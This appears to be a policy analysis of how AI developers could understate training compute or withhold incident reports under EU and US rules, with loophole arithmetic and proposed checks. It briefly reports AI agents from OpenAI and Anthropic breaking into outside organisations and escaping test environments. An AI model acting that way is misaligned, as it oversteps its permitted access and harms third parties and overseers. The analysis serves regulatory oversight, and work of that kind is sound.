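The European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*, 2026). The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A law passed in July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

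In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set a higher threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who estimates the compute | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
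| Usual deadline for an incident report | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their compute figure with the state, so each developer works out for itself whether the law applies. Its penalties cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also covers thresholds and incident reports, and provides for audits. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the value of such audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

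The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

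Incident reports depend on the developer noticing an event and deciding that it meets the legal definition. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he is right, the EU found out only because OpenAI chose to tell the public. His complaint doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because that depends on whether the break-in counted as a "serious incident".

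### How developers estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the most operations each chip can do per second, and U the share of that maximum it achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and each could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they had run for 70 days, the total would have been about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of their maximum and about 3.0 × 10²⁵ at 30%. U is usually between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

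The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

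This formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues includes this computation and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula's result is about 6% too low.

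Both results are about four times the EU's threshold, so the choice of formula makes no legal difference for this model. It could matter for a smaller model. If the simple formula gave 0.96 × 10²⁵, the same correction would raise the figure to about 1.03 × 10²⁵ and bring the model under the stricter rules.

Estimates from the hardware and parameter methods can differ by up to a factor of two. The Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵ without exceeding the margin. In its guidelines, the Commission also asks developers to use their best judgement and record their assumptions, so they aren't entitled to simply pick the lowest figure. But a developer that wanted a low figure could still make several defensible choices that reduce it, as a bank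 can when it models its own risks.

### Which operations count

Definitions can change the compute total by more than the choice of method does. The AI Act refers to the compute used to improve a model before its release but does not fully list what that includes. The Commission's guidelines add some detail.

| Activity | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
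| Generating artificial training data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Failed experiments that taught researchers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model that then teaches this one | No |

Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating artificial text and 8 × 10²⁴ training a model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, only the 8 × 10²⁴ counts and the model falls below the threshold, although the model is the same. The developer might lose more than it gains by publishing, since competitors could use the text too.

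Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out all compute used to generate reusable artificial data, partly because it is hard to tell which model produced a given text. They acknowledged that the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later changes to the model, but not artificial data. Two developers could therefore report different totals for identical work if they followed different laws.

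The rule on parent models leaves a larger gap. A developer might use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then another 6 × 10²⁴ to generate training data with it and train a smaller model on that data. Only the second amount counts towards the smaller model's total, even if the smaller model has learned to do much of what the larger one can.

Two reasonable rules for counting compute can give very different results. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's guidelines give a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵. They thought this more practical, but warned that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They also warned that any definition encourages developers to design models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

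A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, such a company may take on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company may not know the original figure, so the guidelines also provide simpler thresholds.

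Even the two-week deadline depends on judgement, because it starts when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe a process in which a developer has a rough design one to three months before training and commits its hardware a few days to two weeks before. They suggest counting the two weeks from that commitment. This works less well for continuously updated models, which may have no single moment of commitment.

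These rules leave room for relabelling, but that isn't evidence that any developer has done it. Researchers could check whether models bunch just below the 10²⁵ threshold, as they did with Colombia's poverty scores. They would need more than the EU's notifications, because developers below the threshold don't have to send one. Bunching also wouldn't prove relabelling, since an honest developer might train a slightly smaller model to avoid the extra duties and report its size accurately.

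### Employees who ran up their token counts

The clearest distortion so far is in a different record, the number of AI tokens that technology companies' employees use at work. Companies pay for these tokens, so they already count them accurately. In 2026 several companies showed employees' counts to their colleagues or set targets for AI use, and some employees began to use AI for no useful purpose.

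At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by AI token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Together, the ranked employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. In the industry newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely calculates that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's standard prices, and perhaps more than $100 million with a discount. Engineers told him that many colleagues were running AI agents that achieved little, and that those at the top of the leaderboard produced work they then threw away.

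Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by token use. Some employees ran an internal tool called MeshClaw on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several didn't believe it, and one said managers were looking at the figures anyway.

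An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that he asked an AI system questions the documentation already answered, had it build features he never intended to use, and gave it tasks he could have done faster himself. He was fairly new and worried about his job, and did not want to appear to use too little AI.

At Salesforce, employees could see a minimum expected level of spending on AI and look up how much their colleagues had spent. Many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spends 5% more than last month's average, the average rises by 5% a month and doubles in a little over 14 months, even if nobody finds a new use for AI.

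In this case of padding, the meter counted the tokens correctly, but the count was a poor measure of how much useful work employees did with AI. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the record was very easy to manipulate, because an employee could start an agent in seconds and the employer paid the bill. So even a weak incentive was enough to distort it, as with the Indian school tests, where teachers inflated scores although little depended on them. Amazon's assurance also shows that a company can't always remove the stakes by saying there are none.

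The evidence is journalistic, and some of it is second-hand. The Decoder relays the Financial Times's reporting on Amazon, while Gergely takes Meta's figures from the news outlet The Information and relies on engineers he doesn't name. Nobody measured how much of the usage was wasteful, so we don't know how many of the 60.2 trillion tokens were padding. Heavy use can also be productive. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive.

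One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted employees to use AI more because records of that use could help train its next model. If so, some of the extra use served a purpose, though records of pointless tasks may not be good training material.

Meta's leaderboard came down after The Information wrote about it. Shopify, which had built one in 2025, renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The company also cuts off employees whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm it was intentional, which has caught agents running out of control. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are working on. Gergely thinks this discourages padding because employees would be embarrassed to explain it. Thawar has also found it more informative to see who spends the most per token than who spends the most overall. This account comes mainly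 from Thawar, and Shopify hasn't shown how much each change helped.

### Figures that developers calculate about themselves

Some developers also publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company defined the measure, supplied the work being rated and, as it acknowledged, used its own models to rate it.

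Unreliable ratings don't necessarily explain the increase. If the models wrongly attributed a fixed share of human-led work to Claude, that share must have been very small, because the February figure was only 1%. But some of the rise could have come from the models becoming more likely to attribute work to Claude over those six months, or from a change in the kind of work that Anthropic recorded. People outside the company could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

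The index bears on Anthropic's own commitments, because the company's safety policy treats the automation of AI research as a risk that may call for stronger safeguards. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the figure to be high or low. A high figure may impress investors and support the company's public argument that the industry should slow down, but it could also increase pressure on Anthropic to restrict its own work. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has distorted the index.

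OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict the announcement, but a company with a stricter definition might have concluded from the same results that it hadn't reached the goal.

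## When monitoring compute or deployment logs would change what is reported

The EU's rules on training compute are too new for anyone to have compared many developers' declarations with independent measurements. Any forecast has to rest on records from other fields, and these suggest five questions:

- How much does the record decide? Insurers looked harder for dementia once Medicare paid for it again.
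- Does it decide at a line? Markers in New York raised scores that fell just short of the pass mark.
- How much room does the definition leave? Greece recorded grants to state-owned companies as share purchases.
- Who else holds the same record? Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had also reported.
- What does it cost to admit bad news? Many pilots hide symptoms that could ground them, but pilots also send NASA reports of their own mistakes.

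No single answer settles the matter. Indian schools inflated test scores even when little depended on them, because it was easy.

### Training compute near the threshold

A developer that crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the first time has to set up risk assessments, stronger security and incident reporting. It can probably extend these to its next model at a lower cost, so the reported compute figure matters most to a company approaching the threshold for the first time. Even then, a low figure doesn't guarantee exemption, because the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The more an authority uses the threshold this way, the less a developer gains from reporting a low figure.

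Whether a developer would underreport compute also depends on how far it is from the threshold. Meta would have had to leave out about three quarters of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B to get below it, while a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to leave out less than a tenth. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, so leading developers are probably now far above the threshold. This growth also limits how long a smaller developer could stay below the threshold by underreporting. If its training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, understating it by a sixth delays the crossing by only about six weeks.

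The definition gives developers a lot of choice in what to count, as the rules on artificial data and parent models showed. The European Commission (2025) also lets them leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers, and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. A developer that makes a defensible choice among these rules runs little risk of a fine, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. Developers close to the threshold are therefore more likely to relabel compute than to report false figures.

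Declaring a large model brings duties but no fine, so a developer has less to lose from an honest declaration than a pilot has from disclosing a heart condition. Correcting an old figure is riskier, because the developer has to admit that it missed the deadline for notifying the Commission. Developers will probably leave some mistakes uncorrected for this reason.

### Two companies and the maximum fine

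The condition pF ≥ g from the audit models gives a rough idea of how much checking the EU needs. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €200 million could save €3 million in testing and security costs by falsely declaring that its model is below the threshold. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover (€6 million). If the Commission imposes the maximum, the expected fine is at least as large as the saving once the chance of detection reaches 3/15, or 20%.

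A developer with a turnover of €50 billion might gain €300 million, or about two days' sales, by avoiding a delay to a new model. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the gain is again 20% of the maximum fine.

The fine can be lower than the maximum, however. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the rule, requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate. A court can then reduce the fine.

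| Share of the maximum imposed | Fine for the smaller company | Fine for the larger company | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €15 million | €1.5 billion | 20% |
| 50% | €7.5 million | €750 million | 40% |
| 25% | €3.75 million | €375 million | 80% |
| 10% | €1.5 million | €150 million | Even certain detection isn't enough |

The limit also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If the larger company's turnover had been only €20 billion the year before, the limit would be €600 million, and the required chance of detection would rise to 50%.

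Other costs lower the necessary chance. Suppose the Commission fines the larger company half the original maximum and also keeps the model off the European market for a month. If a fifth of the company's sales come from Europe and all of them depend on this model, it loses about €830 million in revenue. Together with the €750 million fine, this brings the necessary chance back down to about 19%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because not all lost revenue is lost profit.

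Whether the Commission can reach a 20% chance of catching a large false entry depends on how many models it has to watch. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to a Polish news report, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. With three or four officials per company, it could probably reach 20%. But Erben and colleagues forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would pass the threshold, for dates up to August 2026. At the top of that range, each official would have about 56 models to watch. The companies with most to gain from reporting a low figure are also unlikely to be among the ten that get the most attention.

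### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues review ways to check what developers declare. They wrote for the Commission's research service, but their views are their own.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare estimates based on hardware, model size and energy use | Figures that don't fit together | The developer supplies most of the inputs |
| Ask cloud providers for their records | The most compute a customer could have used for training | Unclear legal powers, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe |
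| Make cloud providers identify large customers | Developers that declared nothing | Needs cooperation from other countries |
| Map large groups of chips | Who could train such a model | Intrusive if it involves surveillance |
| Compare a model's performance with its declared compute | Models that perform suspiciously well | More efficient training also improves performance |
| Protect whistleblowers | What employees know | Somebody has to come forward |

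Comparing estimates is the easiest check, since the Commission can already demand the documents. It works well against careless errors, but Erben and colleagues warn that it can't rule out fraud, because several figures from the same company can agree and still all be false.

Cloud providers' records are closer to the bank and employer reports that keep tax evasion low. A provider needs to know how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, to bill them. The advantage shrinks when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company or depend heavily on each other. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for data that supports their declarations. If most developers near the threshold did this, the Commission could concentrate on the rest.

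Customer identification has a precedent in anti-money-laundering rules. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More ambitious proposals would build monitoring into the chips. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective but say the technology isn't available yet.

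### When an honest error looks like a misstatement

Honest estimates of compute based on hardware and on model size can differ by up to a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues consider a difference of more than tenfold implausible. A regulator with its own estimate could therefore accept a declaration half that size as honest, but suspect misreporting if the declaration were less than a tenth of it.

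| Declared compute (FLOP) | Regulator's estimate (FLOP) | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Either figure could be an honest estimate |
| 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | The developer needs to explain the difference |
| 0.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | This is evidence of a breach |

If honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a declaration between 0.5 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁵ could come either from a careful developer that has underestimated a model above the 10²⁵ threshold or from one that knows its model is above it. Outside this band, an honest error rarely changes which duties apply. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, about one in ten would fall inside the band.

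Hardware can cause some discrepancies in compute records even when everyone reports honestly. Chips can run several jobs at once, and the usual measurements don't show how much work each job did. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of demanding a log for every chip. Averages are practical, but they give regulators less to check.

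The band should be narrower for a developer with good records. When researchers had all the necessary information, the two methods gave similar results, so such a developer should be able to explain most of a twofold difference. A regulator that asks for the developer's documented assumptions can often tell which one caused the difference, though not always why the developer chose it.

Checking many models can also reveal deliberate understatement that could pass for an honest error in a single case. Honest errors should go in both directions, while a developer trying to avoid the duties will only understate. Suppose a regulator re-estimates 20 models near the line. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about ten declarations should be too low, and 17 or more would be too low only about once in 800 such checks. The regulator would have to allow for methods that tend to err in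 one direction, such as the simple formula, which leaves out some of the work on long texts.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so some proposals would set the threshold relative to the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. They warn that this could lead the main developers to disclose information strategically.

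Suppose the threshold is set at one-tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, and a leading developer's smaller model at 8 × 10²⁵ is covered. If the developer announces a new run of 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and the smaller model is no longer covered. But the higher threshold would also exempt rivals' models below 10²⁶. A leading developer that wants its rivals to face the stricter rules therefore has a reason not to disclose its largest run.

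Developers who want to avoid the duties triggered by a fixed compute threshold have a reason to understate their compute. If the threshold follows the frontier, the incentive may be to understate or overstate, depending on who benefits, and one company's disclosure changes the rules for everyone else. Regular reviews create a similar problem because developers know when an announcement would have the most influence. Erben and colleagues still favour continuous assessment by an expert body, though they admit that strategic disclosure could affect it too. They also mention using the overall growth trend instead of the largest run, which would reduce the influence of any single disclosure.

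Other measures also have problems. A limit on training cost would have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments count, so its definition might be even more open to interpretation. Test scores measure capabilities more directly, but a developer can influence them, and the model evaluators test may differ from the one customers use.

### Reasons to expect little distortion

There are good reasons to expect companies to report compute honestly. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so regulators can watch them closely. The fines are large, many employees know how much hardware a training run used, and bills for the chips leave a record.

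The argument about employees works if enough of them know what the company declared. In Kleven and colleagues' model, if each informed employee has a 1% chance of revealing a false report, it takes 23 of them to reach the 20% chance of detection in the earlier examples. If each has a 0.1% chance, it takes more than 220. A large training run may involve hundreds of people, but probably far fewer know both the true total and the figure reported to the Commission. The EU has made it easier for them to come forward. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. The suits against Kaiser suggest that whistleblowers can be effective, but also that a case may take more than a decade.

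Bills are good evidence of how many chips a developer used, but weaker evidence of which work counts. Suppose a cloud provider's records are consistent with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer might have used 0.8 × 10²⁵ for training that counts and the rest for failed experiments and testing, which don't. The bill would rule out a declaration that left most of the hardware unexplained, but it couldn't settle a dispute about how to classify the work.

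Statistical checks are also harder with so few companies. Geruso and Layton could compare thousands of counties, and researchers in Colombia had millions of scores, but there may be too few models near 10²⁵ to reveal bunching. Nobody yet knows what share of the maximum fine the Commission will impose.

On balance, the argument that developers won't distort their reports is convincing for large false entries by leading ones, who have little to gain from them anyway. It is weaker for defensible reporting choices by smaller developers near the threshold. The whole argument is also weaker for incidents, because a company that fails to report an incident may be the only party that knows about it.

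### Incidents and usage

An incident report can have more serious consequences than a compute figure. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), inadequate safeguards can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A report may therefore supply evidence against the company that sent it.

Developers must decide whether each event counts as a serious incident, and the definition leaves room for disagreement. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, and that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these events. Some argue that the law applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply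 once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Until a court decides, a developer could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

A direct question from the regulator leaves a company less room for interpretation. A company can dispute whether a break-in was a "serious incident" more easily than whether a model left its test environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

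If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may find traces there, and it has no reason to protect the agent's developer. But if an agent leaves its test environment and does no visible damage, the developer's logs may be the only evidence. Developers also decide what to log and how closely to check it, so a developer that monitors its models less will find fewer incidents.

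Records of ordinary use could be distorted in either direction. Developers would have a reason to flag fewer misuse attempts if regulators treated a high count as a sign of a dangerous model, and more if regulators treated it as a sign of good monitoring. The number of users may also matter, since the EU can consider a model's reach when it decides which models need stricter rules. A developer might prefer to report a low figure to the EU and a high one to investors, so comparing the two would be an easy check. The figures could still differ for a good reason, for example if only one of them includes people who use the model through another company's app.

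### The price of silence

To remove the financial incentive to hide an incident, the penalty for a reported incident (r) has to be no more than the expected penalty for silence (pF), which is the probability of discovery times the total penalty after discovery. Suppose a reported incident leads to a €50 million fine for poor safeguards. If outsiders would discover one in five hidden incidents, the total penalty after discovery has to be at least €250 million, of which €200 million is for the silence. The total has to be at least €100 million if they would discover half, and at least €1 billion if they would discover one in twenty.

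The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for poor safeguards and for misleading answers. Article 101's factors for setting a fine include the gravity of the breach and commitments under codes of practice, but not whether the company reported itself. The Commission could use its discretion to treat companies that report themselves more leniently, but a developer can't count on this the way an American pilot can count on the protection for reports to NASA.

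The American penalties are much smaller. If an unreported incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a developer that stays silent would pay an average of at most $200,000 in fines under California's maximum. A developer that expects a report to cost more than that in legal fees and lost customers has no financial reason to send it, unless discovery would also damage its reputation. That damage could easily exceed the fine, and it may be the main reason for large companies to report.

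The probability p differs from one incident to the next. Developers would probably report a break-in quickly if the victim is likely to trace it, and more slowly if only their own logs reveal it. The authority would then learn mainly about incidents it would probably have heard about anyway. Raising the fine for poor safeguards without raising the penalty for not reporting would make this worse.

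A developer could also avoid having to decide whether to report incidents by not looking for them. The EU's fines cover negligence, which should discourage the most obvious neglect, but a regulator would have to show how much monitoring was enough. Protecting companies that report promptly would help more if it applied only to those that monitor their models properly.

### Who pays the evaluators

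Outside evaluators could find some of what developers miss or leave out. According to TVN24, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the Commission had sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. Inconsistent methods make it easier for a company to find an evaluator whose approach suits it.

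If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat did. That incentive is stronger when there are few developers. By the same arithmetic as for auditors, an evaluator with three equally profitable clients gains by refusing to file a false report for one of them only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. The EU could copy the Gujarat remedy by assigning evaluators, paying them centrally and repeating tests at random. Tests are easier to repeat on a model than on a factory chimney, provided the developer keeps the same version available.

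### Evidence that would test these predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers near the threshold understate compute more than others | Most declarations just below 10²⁵ are lower than outside estimates | Errors go in both directions, whatever the distance from the line |
| Relabelling is more common than false entries | Developers' documented assumptions explain most of the gaps | Cloud records reveal large training runs missing from developers' files |
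| Developers that rent chips report more accurately than those that own them | Smaller gaps for renters with models of similar size | Similar gaps for both |
| A threshold tied to the frontier changes when developers disclose large runs | Disclosures cluster before reviews of the threshold | The timing stays the same |
| Developers mainly report incidents that outsiders can see | Inspections find many unreported incidents in internal logs | Many reports concern events that nobody outside knew about |
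| Evaluators chosen by developers are more lenient | Assigned evaluators find more problems in the same models | Both groups find the same problems |

Testing the compute predictions requires figures for models below the threshold. These should exist, because every developer of a general-purpose model has to document the compute it used and give the AI Office this information on request, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission could request the figures from all developers with models between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and check a random sample against cloud providers' records.

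The number of incident reports is a poor test here, as it is for pilots' mistakes, because better monitoring or greater honesty would also raise it. A better test would resemble the check on nursing homes, which started from hospital bills. Researchers could collect incidents from the affected organisations' own records, then count how many the developers had already reported.
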